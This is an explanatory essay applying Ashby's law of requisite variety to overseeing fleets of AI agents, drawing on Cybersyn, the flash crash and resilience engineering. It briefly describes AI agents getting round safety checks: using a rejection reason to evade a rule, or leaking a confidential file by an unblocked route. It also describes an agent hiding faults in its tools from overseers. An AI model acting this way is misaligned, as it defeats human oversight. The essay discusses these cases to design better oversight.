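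Chile's industrial managers had relied on long printed reports of monthly or yearly data. Beer planned for each factory to send a few figures every day by telex, a network of teleprinters, to the one mainframe computer available. Engineers studied each enterprise to choose its indicators and set an acceptable range for each indicator. A program called Cyberstride then compared new figures with its forecasts and estimated whether a change was a passing anomaly, the start of a trend or a lasting shift. The government could ignore normal figures and concentrate on the industries in most difficulty.

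The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in critical notes also titled *Project Cybersyn* (2022), explains that a warning was meant to go to the factory first, so that its managers could try to solve the problem themselves. This rule served as an attenuator and protected the factory's independence. In practice, staff alerted the factory, the central telex room and the project's director at the same time. The program also returned results too slowly to give early warning, and busy managers had little reason to send their figures promptly.

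The most severe test came in October 1972, when thousands of truck owners went on strike to bring the economy to a halt. The government used the telex network to find open roads, track its own trucks and send fuel and raw materials where they were most needed. Beer estimated the traffic at 2,000 messages a day. Even if every message had passed through the command centre, each of its 20 machines would have handled about 100 a day, or four an hour, which people could read in full.

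Shalizi points out that the response to the strike made no apparent use of Cyberstride or of the futuristic operations room that made the project famous, and that telegrams would have worked as well. Cyberstride tracked indicators that engineers had chosen for each factory, but the government now needed to know about roads and trucks. An open text channel could carry news that nobody had planned for. The part of Cybersyn with the best record in the crisis therefore let more information through instead of filtering it.

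How much the network achieved is uncertain. Medina credits it with helping the government survive. Shalizi notes that the strike ended in a political compromise that brought generals into the cabinet, but accepts that the network probably gave Allende more time and a better bargaining position.

Edwards (2026) estimated the effect in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, using monthly data for twenty industrial sectors. The strike cut total output by about 9%. The four sectors the government prioritized did an average of 17 index points better than a model of the trucking shock predicted. Their advantage over the other sectors was at the 90th percentile of what random choices of priority sectors would produce, so chance alone would give a gap that large about one time in ten.

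The protection was concentrated in sectors with state ownership, simple supply chains and military help with distribution, so it is hard to credit the telex network alone. Food and beverages, where coordination mattered most, gained no measurable protection from their priority status. Flores came to believe that Cybersyn could not regulate Chile's larger problems, such as runaway inflation, falling copper prices and the threat of a coup. Better information would not have given the government a way to respond to them. The coup in September 1973 ended the project.

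The systems philosopher Werner Ulrich raised a different objection in *A Critique of Pure Cybernetic Reason* (1981). He argued that Beer's model concerns how well an organisation pursues its purposes and gives the people inside it no means of questioning those purposes. An authoritarian government could therefore use the same design to tighten its control.

Beer defended the system by arguing that it gave power away. He wanted workers to control its use and to build the models of their own factories, because nobody knew a plant better than the people who worked in it. He also wanted an operations room that people could use without being able to type. The model itself partly supports this defence, since a centre with limited capacity has to leave most decisions to the units.

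The record supports Ulrich, however. Shalizi found that engineers, rather than workers, determined what to measure, and that staff easily bypassed the safeguard for factories. The argument from limited capacity also protects the units only while the centre cannot handle the detail. Faster computers weaken that protection, so units that are meant to stay independent also need legal or contractual rights.

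### Devices for AI systems

Engineers can reduce the variety that reaches the overseer of an AI-dependent system by preventing disturbances or by hiding them. Both leave the overseer less to review, but only prevention protects the outcome. The invented fleet, which takes 200,000 actions a day, 200 of them harmful, can illustrate what several common methods remove and what their drawbacks are.

*Limits on permitted actions* remove whole classes of disturbance. Suppose messages to outsiders make up 15% of the fleet's actions but 60% of the harmful ones. If the company blocks these messages, the agents take 30,000 fewer actions a day, of which 120 would have been harmful, so the block prevents 249 harmless actions for every harmful one. Agents may still reach the same harmful result by another route, for instance by placing a confidential file in a folder that outsiders can read. Agents are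 also regulators in their own tasks, so a limit takes away some of their responses, such as contacting a supplier to chase a late delivery.

Telukunta and colleagues describe research in which, when a safety check rejects an action, the agent receives the reason and can plan again. This worked better than only allowing or blocking each action. It preserves more useful work, although the reason may also help an agent find a way around the rule.

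*Rate limits* do the most to reduce peaks. The fleet's twenty reviewers can read 750 flagged actions an hour. At the usual rate of flagging, a cap of 35,000 actions an hour would keep flags to about 730 an hour, just within their capacity. The cap would delay urgent work, and it would not help if the number of flags rose because a larger share of actions was suspicious.

A rate limit can also change how an error grows. If a faulty instruction starts in one agent and the number of affected agents doubles every minute, it will reach 1,024 agents after ten minutes. If the system allows at most ten new agents a minute to receive it, the total after ten minutes is 76. Replacing exponential growth with steady growth gives a slow overseer a much better chance of stopping the error. However, the limit has to apply to the route by which the error spreads, which the engineers may not know in advance.

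*Staged release* exposes a small part of the system to a new model before the rest. If other staff carry out repairs, the reviewers have time for 1,800 extra checks a day. They could then read everything the new model does in a first stage covering just under 1% of the fleet. In ten days they would expect to see a fault that affects one action in 1,000 about 18 times. They would have only a 16% chance of seeing a fault that affects one action in 100,000, although it would occur twice a day after full release. A longer trial would find more such faults but would also delay improvements for most users.

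Some faults appear only at a large scale. Telukunta and colleagues cite experiments in which groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents developed shared conventions and collective biases that no agent had individually. A small first stage might never produce these. They also warn that when companies automate the release of agents, interactions among the agents can grow faster than anyone can oversee. Where people had to release agents by hand, the slow pace limited how fast those interactions could grow.

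*Standard interfaces* reduce the number of forms in which the same request can arrive. If every agent has to state its proposed action, its target and its reason in the same layout, a reviewer might check each action in 60 seconds instead of 96, and the team could check 9,600 actions a day instead of 6,000. But information that does not fit the layout may be lost. Standardisation can also create shared weaknesses, since agents built on the same model may all fail in the same way.

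*Automatic halts* stop the system when some measurement crosses a limit. They prevent further actions while people investigate, but they stop useful work too. An unnecessary one-hour halt during the fleet's eight-hour day would prevent almost 25,000 harmless actions. The system also needs a safe state to stop in, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it worse than before.

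Telukunta and colleagues propose a more gradual method based on an error budget, the amount of failure that a company will tolerate in a given period. Agents receive more autonomy while some of the budget remains and lose it as the budget runs out. This makes the acceptable set explicit, but it requires an accurate count of errors. If the company tolerates 300 missed harmful actions a month, or ten a day, and misses double to 20 a day, the budget runs out after 15 days. Reviewers who sample unflagged actions could need months to be sure of the increase, so the agents would keep their autonomy long after they should have lost it.

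### The flash crash and trading halts

Financial markets have tested automatic halts in practice. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, major US share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission investigated this "flash crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

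They emphasized one investment firm's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion and tied to a leading share index. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how little time had passed. High-speed traders began passing contracts back and forth, which increased the volume and so made the program sell faster.

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover. Five seconds was too short for people to confer, but it was long enough to interrupt programs that were reacting to one another. The pause applied only to the futures, however, and disorder continued in individual shares. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their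 values minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

The authorities then introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares whose prices moved by 10% within five minutes, and later added price bands outside which nobody could trade. But on 24 August 2015, another turbulent day, these rules triggered 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. The price of such a fund depends on the shares it holds, so traders struggled to value funds while some of those shares were not trading. A halt that calms one market can thus deprive traders in related markets of information they need, and a company that halts one group of agents may cause similar trouble for others that depend on their output.

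### Slowing development

A developer can also introduce new AI systems more slowly. This works like a rate limit on changes to the system rather than on its daily actions. Each new model may have abilities and faults that overseers cannot yet respond to, and a slower pace gives them more time to prepare.

The benefit of a delay depends on whether it happens once or permanently slows the pace of releases. Suppose a public authority needs ten weeks to test a model and a developer releases one every eight weeks. The authority falls another two weeks behind with each release. A single four-week delay lets it catch up by four weeks, but after two more releases the backlog is as large as before. If the developer instead releases a model every ten weeks, the backlog stops growing. In Naito's result about load and capacity, too, a lower growth rate helps for much longer than a single cut.

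Delaying one stage of development may postpone dangerous abilities by much less than the length of the delay. If the developer's staff continue their research during the pause, the next model may improve more than it otherwise would have, and overseers then face a bigger change at once. Competitors may also carry on as before. But a short delay can be worthwhile if the developer uses it to fix a known weakness in security or monitoring, because the gain then comes from better regulation and can outlast the pause. An analyst has to weigh these benefits against the useful work that a safer model could have done in the meantime.

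### When a filter discards the signal that mattered

Every attenuator depends on a judgement about what is unimportant, and that judgement can be wrong. The selling program of May 2010 used data on trading volume but not price, so it could not respond to the price collapse it was helping to cause. Cyberstride monitored indicators from each factory, but in October 1972 the government needed information about the roads, which those indicators did not cover.

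Averages and totals can hide a problem even when the data is complete. Suppose harmful actions in the fleet fall from 200 a day to 180, and a manager sees only this 10% improvement. Harmful actions by the agents that serve one hospital may have risen tenfold, from two a day to 20, while those by all other agents fell from 198 to 160.

Information theory makes the loss precise. If an overseer learns about a disturbance D only through a summary S, then the overseer's response R can carry no more information about D than S does:

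I(D;R) ≤ I(D;S)

Skill, time and extra staff cannot overcome this limit unless they give the overseer another source of information. A company can provide one by sampling the material its filters discard and breaking down totals for the groups most at risk. It can also keep a plain-text channel, like the Chilean telex, where staff and customers can report problems that fit no category. An alarm like Beer's helps with harms that somebody has already classed as severe. AI systems now do much of this filtering, and their errors need separate testing.

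Some organisations have arrangements that block complaints, which reduces the variety that reaches their managers. The economist Dan Davies calls these arrangements accountability sinks. According to Chicago Reference's *The Unaccountability Machine*, a description of Davies's book of the same name, they leave decisions to complicated rule books or standard procedures, so that nobody can identify the source of a mistake. According to Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, Davies holds that such a sink "has to break a link" between the people a decision affects and the system that made it.

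A Working Library gives the example of a hotel company whose senior manager cuts the cleaning staff to save money. A guest arrives to find the room unready. The clerk can offer a voucher but not a room, and neither can tell the manager what the decision has done. The manager's figures show the saving but not the effect on the guest. A company creates the same kind of sink if it lets an AI system answer all complaints and gives customers no way to reach anyone who can change its rules. So does a bank that gives refused applicants no appeal.

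Davies (2026), in *nice way and nasty way*, lists three options for a controller whose system has become more complicated: become smarter, simplify the system, or stop trying to control it in so much detail. Davies counts industrialisation as an example of simplifying. Davies also suspects that many organisations that claim to have become smarter have really given up detailed control, for instance by hiring professional managers and delegating to them.

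Giving up detailed control is reasonable if somebody else takes it on. A hotel group can let each hotel decide how many cleaners it needs if the local manager has the money to hire them and has to answer to guests. If head office keeps the budget and stops listening to complaints, it has given up responsibility as well as variety, and the guests are left to deal with the disturbances.

Davies adds that, under Ashby's law, the variety of a system and that of its regulator will come back into balance whether or not anyone plans for it, in "the nice way" or "the nasty way". This claim starts from the popular, stricter version of the law and goes further than Ashby's theorem, which does not prove that a mismatch must end. A company can run for years with too few overseers if the harm falls on its customers.

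The distinction is still useful as design advice. A company that sees its reviewers falling behind can choose which permissions to withdraw from its agents and which work to slow, and warn the customers who depend on that work. If it waits for a serious failure, it may have to switch off the whole fleet at once, including the agents that were working well.

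## Raising the variety of people and organisations

An organisation that cannot reduce disturbances any further can give its staff more ways to deal with them. Researchers in resilience engineering, a branch of safety research, concentrate on this remedy and often cite Ashby's law to support it. The field grew out of research on accidents, and Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and Nancy Leveson edited its founding volume in 2006. Hollnagel later described two approaches to safety. In Safety-I, organisations try to make as few things as possible go wrong, mainly by finding and removing the causes of accidents. In Safety-II, they try to make as much work as possible go right, and they study how people manage this on ordinary days.

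### Variation in people's work

In the lecture slides *Resilience Engineering*, Hollnagel (2010) assumes that people have to adjust their work to changing conditions, and that these adjustments lead to successes as well as failures. He contrasts this with a traditional view in which designers foresee every contingency, procedures are complete, and people who depart from them are a liability. An organisation that eliminated the adjustments would lose the successes too, so its managers should encourage useful variation and dampen the combinations that cause harm.

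Suppose a rule requires reviewers of the invented fleet to reject any action that deletes a customer's records. One reviewer approves a deletion because the customer requested it and has a legal right to it. The rule allows only rejection, even when a deletion should be approved, so the reviewer adds a response that the rule lacks.

Ashby's theorem supports only part of this argument, because variation in a regulator's moves helps only to the extent that it carries information about the disturbance. A control room might face four equally likely conditions, each with its own correct response. Staff who always choose correctly show two bits of variety, all of it useful. Staff who choose correctly three-quarters of the time, and otherwise pick one of the other responses at random, also show two bits, but only 0.8 bits are related to the conditions. If an organisation tells its staff to be more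 flexible but doesn't help them distinguish the conditions, their responses may vary more without improving regulation.

### Requisite imagination

Whoever builds a mechanical regulator or trains a human one can prepare it only for situations that somebody has thought of. Hollnagel (2024) therefore argues in *Staying in Nested Loops* that a regulator's variety depends on "requisite imagination", the ability to imagine the key aspects of the future one is planning for. Adamski and Westrum introduced the term in 2003 by analogy with Ashby's "requisite variety".

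James Watt's governor, which controlled the flow of steam into his engines from 1788, needed little variety because a steam engine behaves predictably. Aviation and other large systems that combine people and machines are harder to control. Their training and procedures are based on past events and what their writers can imagine, while there is no obvious limit to what may happen during the rest of the system's life.

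Harms that occur together add to the difficulty. A company with a procedure for each of 31 kinds of harm could still face 465 different pairs and 4,495 groups of three. Many combinations will need no new response, so these figures are upper limits on the number of extra procedures needed. But a procedure for one harm can sometimes make another worse. For example, restoring an agent to yesterday's version may erase the evidence of a theft.

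Hollnagel states the law more strictly than Ashby did, saying that the variety of outcomes can decrease only if the regulator's variety increases, and that a regulator must be able to handle all possible states of the system. His version leaves out buffering and the size of the acceptable set. It would also make imagination a hopeless remedy, because nobody can imagine every state. An overseer can cope with many unforeseen disturbances by using a general response, such as switching to manual work, if it comes in time and its drawbacks are tolerable. Imagination matters most for finding disturbances that no existing response would handle.

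Hollnagel also distinguishes work as designers and managers imagine it from work as people do it. The difference tends to grow with distance from the work. Safety researchers call the people in direct contact with a hazard, such as pilots, the sharp end, and those who set their rules and budgets the blunt end. The terms are relative, and Hollnagel quotes Karlene Roberts's remark that "everybody's blunt end is someone else's sharp end". A pilot sees the effect of an action almost at once. Managers receive reports that others have filtered and interpreted several times, and may wait months or years to learn whether a recommendation worked. Public authorities are even further away, and Hollnagel considers their task nearly impossible.

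Such delays are especially harmful when the system changes quickly. If a developer replaces its model every two months and an authority needs a year to learn whether a new rule has worked, the developer will have replaced the model six times by then. Hollnagel recommends closer cooperation between the two ends, so that people who write procedures know how the work is done. This can reduce the filtering, but it does not help the authority much with effects that take a year to appear.

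### Four abilities and how to assess them

Hollnagel divides resilience into four abilities, which his later writing calls potentials. The 2010 slides give an overall question for each:

1. *Respond.* How ready is the organisation to act when something unexpected happens, and how quickly and efficiently can it do so?
2. *Monitor.* How well can it detect changes in working conditions that may affect its operations?
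3. *Learn.* How well does it use formal and informal opportunities to learn from the past?
4. *Anticipate.* How much effort does it put into what may happen in the near future, and do its leaders treat this as a strategic concern?

In Ashby's game, responding depends on the moves available to R, and monitoring depends on whether R can see D's move. Learning and anticipating take place between games, when an organisation can acquire new moves or discover that the table has changed. Hollnagel holds that an organisation lacking any one of the four is not resilient, even if it excels at the others. The right balance depends on the organisation. A fire brigade relies heavily on responding, while anticipating may matter more to a business.

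Hollnagel's assessment tool, the Resilience Analysis Grid, breaks each ability into detailed questions. Assessors rate the answers on a six-point scale from "excellent" to "missing" and draw the results as a profile. The ten questions on responding are concrete enough to apply to the fleet:

- The first three ask which events have a prepared response, how the organisation chose them, and when it last revised the list. The company would have to explain where its 31 kinds of harm came from and whether anyone had updated them since the agents received new tools.
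- Two more ask what triggers a response and how the organisation knows that the response is adequate. A company might find that nobody had decided how many similar flags should count as one large incident.
- Questions about speed, duration and resources ask how soon the full response is available, how long it can last, and which people and materials are reserved for it. Twenty reviewers who already spend all day on routine flags are not a reserve.
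- The last two ask when to return to normal and how the organisation checks its readiness. A company that has never practised switching off its agents does not know how long this takes.

The grid helps find such gaps, but its scores cannot show that an organisation has enough variety. The people who drew up an incomplete list of events may rate it as excellent because they do not know what is missing. The scale also shares no unit with the disturbances, so a good score cannot replace calculating whether the reviewers can keep up. Hollnagel recommends regular assessments, which at least let an organisation notice when its readiness declines.

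### Varied people who talk to one another

The organisational theorist Karl Weick made a related argument before the term "resilience engineering" was in use. In *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability*, first published in 1987, Weick (2012) argued that organisations become more prone to accidents as their technology grows more complex, and must increase human complexity to match. Using examples from air traffic control and NASA, he recommended better communication and suitable delegation. He also wanted organisations to praise reliability, which makes sense because good regulation is easy to overlook, like the almost flat temperature record of Ashby's better water-bath.

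Weick later developed the argument with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld in a 1999 study of high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with few accidents. According to Psych Safety, a guide to research on safety at work, they found that people in these organisations treat small lapses as information about the health of the whole system, are reluctant to simplify, and maintain requisite variety by using several ways of analysing a problem.

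People with different training also need to communicate, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the 31 kinds of harm are equally common and each reviewer can recognise 20 of them. Ten reviewers with the same training recognise the same 20 kinds between them. Two reviewers with different training could cover all 31, with nine kinds in common. But if each action goes to only one of the two at random, they will recognise only 65% of harmful actions, the same as two reviewers with identical training.

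They would recognise all of them if both read every action, but they could then check only half as many actions. It takes less time for the first reader to ask the other about anything unfamiliar, but this works only if the action looks odd to someone who cannot recognise the harm. Even without consultation, varied training means that no kind of harm is invisible to everyone, so whoever first recognises a new one can warn the others.

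Delegation also increases capacity, because a local manager who can deal with a problem does not have to describe it to head office and wait for orders. The organisation thus avoids the narrow communication channel that limited Ashby's general. *Complexity* (2012), an article on control in complex workplaces, concludes from Ashby's law that classical hierarchies cannot deal with unanticipated variation, and suggests self-organising systems instead. But the law does not rule out hierarchies in which the lower levels handle most disturbances themselves, as in Beer's viable system model.

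Treating reliability as the goal is also risky. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015) criticise organisational research on accidents for confusing reliability with safety. A reliable component does what it is meant to do every time, which can be dangerous. For example, an AI filter that applies a bad rule every time is reliable, and reviewers who enforce the same rule do not make it safer.

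### Adapting when the procedure runs out

Rankin, Lundberg and colleagues (2014), in *Resilience in Everyday Operations*, studied how people adapt when they work close to the margins of safety. They held nine focus groups with people responsible for safety in health care, nuclear power, transport, emergency services and other fields. They used these accounts to develop a "variety space diagram", which shows how a system's own variability, disturbances and constraints affect people's work, and a framework for analysing adaptations.

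The same three elements can describe a hypothetical afternoon at the company that runs the fleet. The system's normal variability is the range of flags its reviewers usually see, and they can read up to 750 an hour. The disturbance is an hour in which 2,000 flags arrive. The main constraint is a rule that reviewers must read flags in order of arrival, which would leave urgent ones waiting for hours.

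The shift leader notices that 1,600 of the flags come from agents using the same supplier's software tool. She pauses those agents and has the team read the other 400 flags first. This breaks the rule but brings the work back within the reviewers' capacity. However, customers have to wait for the paused agents, and if some of the 1,600 flags have another cause, urgent problems among them will wait as well.

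Her idea worked only because she had the authority to pause the agents and her screen showed which tool each one used. The company can also increase its variety by turning her adaptation into a procedure that every shift leader knows, so that it doesn't depend on one person being at work.

Focus groups are good for finding adaptations like this, which official procedures may not mention. They are less suited to measuring how often adaptations succeed, because participants report only what they remember and are willing to discuss.

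### Acting separately and acting together

A shift leader can pause one company's agents, but some disturbances affect many organisations at once. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam therefore measure variety separately at each scale, where the scale of a behaviour is the number of parts that act together in it. Their method divides a system into n groups, calculates the entropy of each group by itself, and adds up the results to give S(n). Information that several groups share counts several times. The complexity at scale n is the amount by which the sum increases when the number of groups rises from n − 1 to n:

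C(n) = S(n) − S(n − 1), with S(0) = 0

Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to read scans, and each has a supervisor who can leave the system on or switch it off. If the two choices are equally likely, each supervisor has one bit of variety. If all 100 supervisors act independently, S(n) is 100 bits for any number of groups, so C(1) is 100 bits and C(n) is zero at every larger scale. If they all follow a single order, each group has one bit of variety, so S(n) = n bits and C(n) is one bit at every scale up to 100.

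In an intermediate arrangement, there are ten regional teams of ten people, and each person follows their own team's order. If every group in the division contains members of all ten teams for as long as possible, C(n) is ten bits at scales 1 to 10 and zero at larger scales.

| Arrangement | Bits at scale 1 | Bits at each scale from 2 to 10 | Bits at each scale from 11 to 100 | Sum over all scales |
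|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate supervisors | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Ten teams of ten | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| One order for everybody | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Separate choices plus one shared order | 101 | 1 | 1 | 200 |

The first three rows have the same sum, and Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove that this always holds. The increases C(1), C(2) and so on add up to S(100), the value when every supervisor forms a separate group, which depends only on what each supervisor can do alone. Reorganising the same people can therefore move complexity between scales but cannot increase the total.

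The fourth row avoids this trade-off by giving each supervisor a second bit. For example, each can choose locally between two settings for the system, while a shared order determines whether it runs. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2019) point out in *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* that the trade-off is exact only for fixed parts with fixed behaviours. A factory can increase both the range and the volume of its products by buying machinery or hiring workers.

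The multi-scale law requires a system to have at least as much complexity as its environment at every scale. Its proof uses the fact that the behaviour of a well-matched part identifies what that part is facing. If two parts of the environment share information, the corresponding parts of the system must therefore share at least as much. Independent supervisors share no information, so they cannot match correlated disturbances.

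Health care needs complexity at small and large scales. Managing individual patients requires many different decisions, each affecting one person, while a vaccination campaign repeats almost the same action for nearly everybody. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam argue that large central organisations are better suited to vaccination campaigns and local ones to individual care. They compare this to warfare, where the advantage goes to a large, tightly controlled army in an open field and to a guerrilla force in the jungle. They rarely calculate complexity in such cases and rely on rough comparisons, which they consider sufficient when the mismatch is large.

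Having enough complexity in total may not help if an organisation divides its people in the wrong way. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam imagine two 200-pound couches and two pairs of friends. Each person can lift 100 pounds but can coordinate only with their own friend, so each pair can move a couch. If each pair splits up between the couches, neither couch moves. Similarly, hospitals may supervise AI through separate radiology and pharmacy departments, but a faulty update affects every department that uses the same supplier. The people who need to coordinate may then have no practice in working together.

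Under central control, the people at the top of a hierarchy choose the actions that involve the whole organisation, so these actions cannot be more complex than the decisions those people can make. Even a small problem can overwhelm them. If ten conditions each need a different one of ten responses, there are 3,628,800 ways to pair them, and managers with all ten responses available still have to work out which pairing is right.

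### When every copy fails alike

Software makes large-scale disturbances more likely because a supplier can run the same model in hundreds of places. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove that replacing one system with m exact copies extends its complexity over m times as many scales. Suppose 100 hospitals each have an AI system that can be in any of five equally likely conditions, so each system has a complexity of 2.3 bits. If the systems are independent, together they have 232 bits at scale 1 and none at larger scales. If they are exact copies that always share the same condition, they have 2.3 bits at every scale from 1 to 100.

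By Ashby's original count, the copies are far easier to supervise, as were the 40 agents that shared one data source. The multi-scale version of the law also requires the response to cover all 100 hospitals. Supervisors can sometimes achieve this without central direction. In Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's example, two unconnected thermostats switch on their heaters together when their rooms get cold together. Similarly, if every supervisor can see the same fault and switch off the local copy, 100 separate decisions will produce the large-scale response.

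Local decisions are not enough when a fault is visible only in combined data. Suppose each of 100 hospitals normally has about four wrong readings a month, and a faulty update raises the average to five. Chance often changes a hospital's monthly count by two, so no supervisor would notice the increase. Across all the hospitals, the total rises from 400 to 500, while chance usually changes it by about 20. Somebody with access to all the reports could detect the fault within a month.

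Local staff may also depend on help that runs out when everyone needs it at once. In one example, each hospital has a 10% chance per year of a failure that forces it to return to human readers, and the region keeps enough spare readers for 20 hospitals. The example assumes that all failures in a year happen at the same time and that the readers have kept their skills.

If the hospitals fail independently, an average of ten fail each year, and the chance that more than 20 fail in the same year is below one in 1,000. If all use the same model and always fail together, the average is still ten a year, but all 100 fail about once every ten years, leaving 80 without spare readers. Even an excellent plan by a supervisor in one hospital could fail because the other 99 had planned to use the same spare readers.

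Using several suppliers reduces the severity of this problem more than its frequency. With five independent suppliers serving 20 hospitals each, more than 20 hospitals would fail in about 8% of years, compared with 10% under a single supplier. But in those years, usually 40 hospitals would fail instead of 100, and the average annual shortfall would drop from eight hospitals to fewer than two. In practice, models from different suppliers may share errors, which would reduce this benefit.

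Sharing can also make individual failures rarer. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam describe 100 ladders, each with a one in ten chance of falling. Tying them together makes any one ladder less likely to fall but creates a real chance that all will fall at once. A supplier that serves 100 hospitals may find and repair more faults than 100 small suppliers could. A public authority that looks only at the failure rate of a typical hospital would see this improvement but not the new danger that all the hospitals could fail at once.

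*The Inherent Instability of Disordered Systems* (Bar-Yam, Lynch and Bar-Yam, 2018) uses a simpler model in which a disturbance at scale k requires a response by k coordinated parts. It concludes that a system with no structure above a certain scale cannot withstand structure that arises above that scale. For example, a society of completely independent people could not build the pipes it needs in a severe drought. The conclusion assumes that coordination is possible and that small-scale disturbances do not break up any large structure that forms.

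Overseers of AI agents who can only approve or reject single actions may therefore be unable to deal with a group of agents that has begun to act together. However, the scale required of a response is how much of the system it changes, not how many people decide on it. One engineer with the authority to withdraw a model can affect all 100 hospitals in minutes. The hospitals need such a person as well as their local supervisors, and that person needs the combined reports to know when to act.

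### Leveson's criticism

Leveson, who helped to edit the 2006 volume, later severely criticised the direction Hollnagel took. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, calls Safety-II "a giant step backward" and argues that Safety-I, as Hollnagel describes it, hardly exists. In 40 years of safety engineering she had never met an engineer who believed that everything could be foreseen. Engineers analysed hazards before accidents happened, as well as looking for causes afterwards, and tried to design systems that would stay safe when people or machines behaved unexpectedly.

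Her main objection to Safety-II is that it concentrates on human operators and neglects the equipment that determines what they can do. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami flooded an electrical supply in the basement that the operators needed, so their skill could not make up for the design. Leveson sets three requirements for a system in which people can be resilient:

1. People must be able to observe that a hazard exists in time to prevent a loss.
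2. They must have accurate and timely information about the state of the system.
3. The design must give them actions that can reverse an error or bring the system to a safe state.

A failure of the first requirement can look like good automation. In some aircraft incidents, an autopilot compensated for a failing engine until it no longer could, and the pilots then had too little time to diagnose the problem. An AI system that works around faults in its tools without reporting them could also leave its overseers with too little time to diagnose a failure.

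Leveson also objects to treating variation as something managers can simply encourage when useful and dampen when harmful, because people often cannot tell which it is until an accident or near miss. An operator may do something unsafe for years without an accident because the other conditions for one have not yet occurred. If a reviewer skips a check 500 times without harm, the record shows with 95% confidence only that skipping it causes harm less than about once in 167 times. That is very little assurance for a fleet that takes 200,000 actions a day.

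Some variation is worth preventing even if this occasionally causes harm. Airlines lock cockpit doors to keep attackers out, although in the 2015 Germanwings crash a locked door helped a suicidal pilot. Prescription software can flag an apparently lethal dose and still let the doctor confirm it. In Ashby's terms, Leveson favours buffering and better information over relying too heavily on the operator's own moves.

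Hollnagel's own writing answers much of this criticism. The 2010 slides recommend dampening harmful variation as well as amplifying useful variation, and present new methods as a supplement to existing ones. The 2024 article says managers and front-line staff should work together to keep variation within acceptable limits. Leveson acknowledges that Hollnagel's 2014 book on Safety-II ends by recommending that organisations also continue their existing practices, but complains that the preceding 200 pages attack them. The two sides therefore disagree less in practice than their language suggests.

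They still disagree about how well anyone can manage variation. Leveson argues that if people could always tell right actions from wrong ones, engineers could automate the work and do without operators. This goes too far, because a person can sometimes recognise a good response without being able to write a general rule for it. The shift leader could see that pausing one group of agents made sense that afternoon, even though nobody had programmed the system to do so. But Leveson is right that the shift leader could act only because the designers had given her the information and the controls. Leveson's paper also promotes her own method of hazard analysis, so it is not a neutral comparison.

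An organisation that oversees AI can use her requirements to check any plan that relies on staff judgement. Training people to recognise more kinds of failure adds no effective variety if their only controls are "approve" and "reject".

### Evidence about accidents

Weick argued from examples, Rankin and colleagues drew on focus groups, and Hollnagel relied largely on general principles. This evidence makes it plausible, but does not establish, that organisations with more varied responses have fewer or milder accidents. Ashby's theorem cannot establish this either, because it gives only a necessary condition for successful regulation.

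*RAG*, a chapter on the Resilience Analysis Grid, states that counting accidents cannot measure resilience, because resilience is something a system does rather than a product it has. This is a reasonable point about measurement, since a badly prepared organisation can be lucky for years. But anyone who claims that resilience prevents accidents still needs evidence about accidents, or about losses that precede them.

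Such evidence is hard to collect because serious accidents are rare. Suppose that an industrial plant has one every 100 years on average, and that greater variety halves the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a study would need about 4,600 plant-years of data from each group, or 460 plants per group over ten years. The plants with more varied responses might also be richer or newer, which could explain their better record.

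Researchers could count near misses, which are more common than accidents. But an organisation that improves its monitoring will discover and report more of them, so its count may rise even as it becomes safer. Measuring how long staff take to contain a problem would partly avoid this difficulty, and would also show whether variety makes accidents milder.

AI-dependent systems are better suited to experiments because they produce so many events. A company could randomly assign reviewers either to ordinary teams or to teams with varied training and authority to pause agents, then plant unfamiliar problems in both groups' work. If ordinary teams managed to contain 40% of the problems and varied teams 55%, about 170 independent problems per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company could also check random samples of the fleet's real actions to see whether harm fell.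 Like Hollnagel's training procedures, the planted problems would be limited to those somebody had imagined in advance.

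## Building a regulator to do the work

People who cannot regulate a system themselves can sometimes build or choose a machine that can. Ashby discussed this approach in the last chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* and compared it to using a crane. The crane driver supplies almost none of the energy that lifts the load, because the lever only directs power from another source. The crane's designer knows that it creates no energy, but people using it to load a ship can reasonably treat it as if it multiplied their strength.

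Regulation can work in the same way. Ashby wrote that the law of requisite variety rules out directly magnifying a regulator's capacity but "does not prohibit supplementation". In his simplest example, fluctuations in the mains voltage threaten somebody's electrical apparatus hundreds of times a second, too often for a person to correct by hand. The owner can choose a television set, a mains stabiliser or a frequency changer from a catalogue. Picking the stabiliser is a choice of one from three, or 1.58 bits, and it protects the apparatus for years. The manufacturer had already made all the other choices that a stabiliser requires.

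### The thermostat and the mechanics

Ashby quantified the gain with another example. A water-bath needs its temperature corrected 100 times a day, and each correction is a one-bit choice between heating and cooling, which adds up to 36,500 bits a year. If the owner can build a thermostat by making 1,000 bits' worth of choices about parts and connections, those 1,000 bits replace 36,500 over the year, an amplification of about 36. After ten days, the thermostat has saved the owner as many bits of choice as it took to build. One that broke after a week would have saved fewer than it took, and Ashby pointed out that a practical person weighs this balance before building anything.

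The thermostat still makes all 36,500 corrections. It gets the information for them from the water through the thermometer, and none of that information has to pass through the owner.

Ashby then imagined twenty men who have to keep the temperature and humidity constant in two thousand rooms. If each room needs 100 corrections a day (the figures here are invented), each man must make 10,000 in an eight-hour shift, with less than three seconds for each. But if every room has an air-conditioner that breaks down twice a year, the men can become mechanics and make 4,000 repairs a year, or 200 each. The rest of the regulation comes from the people who designed and made the machines, and from the rooms, whose temperature and humidity act directly on the conditioners. Ashby added that a doctor who keeps the mechanics healthy could claim to regulate the rooms at a third level.

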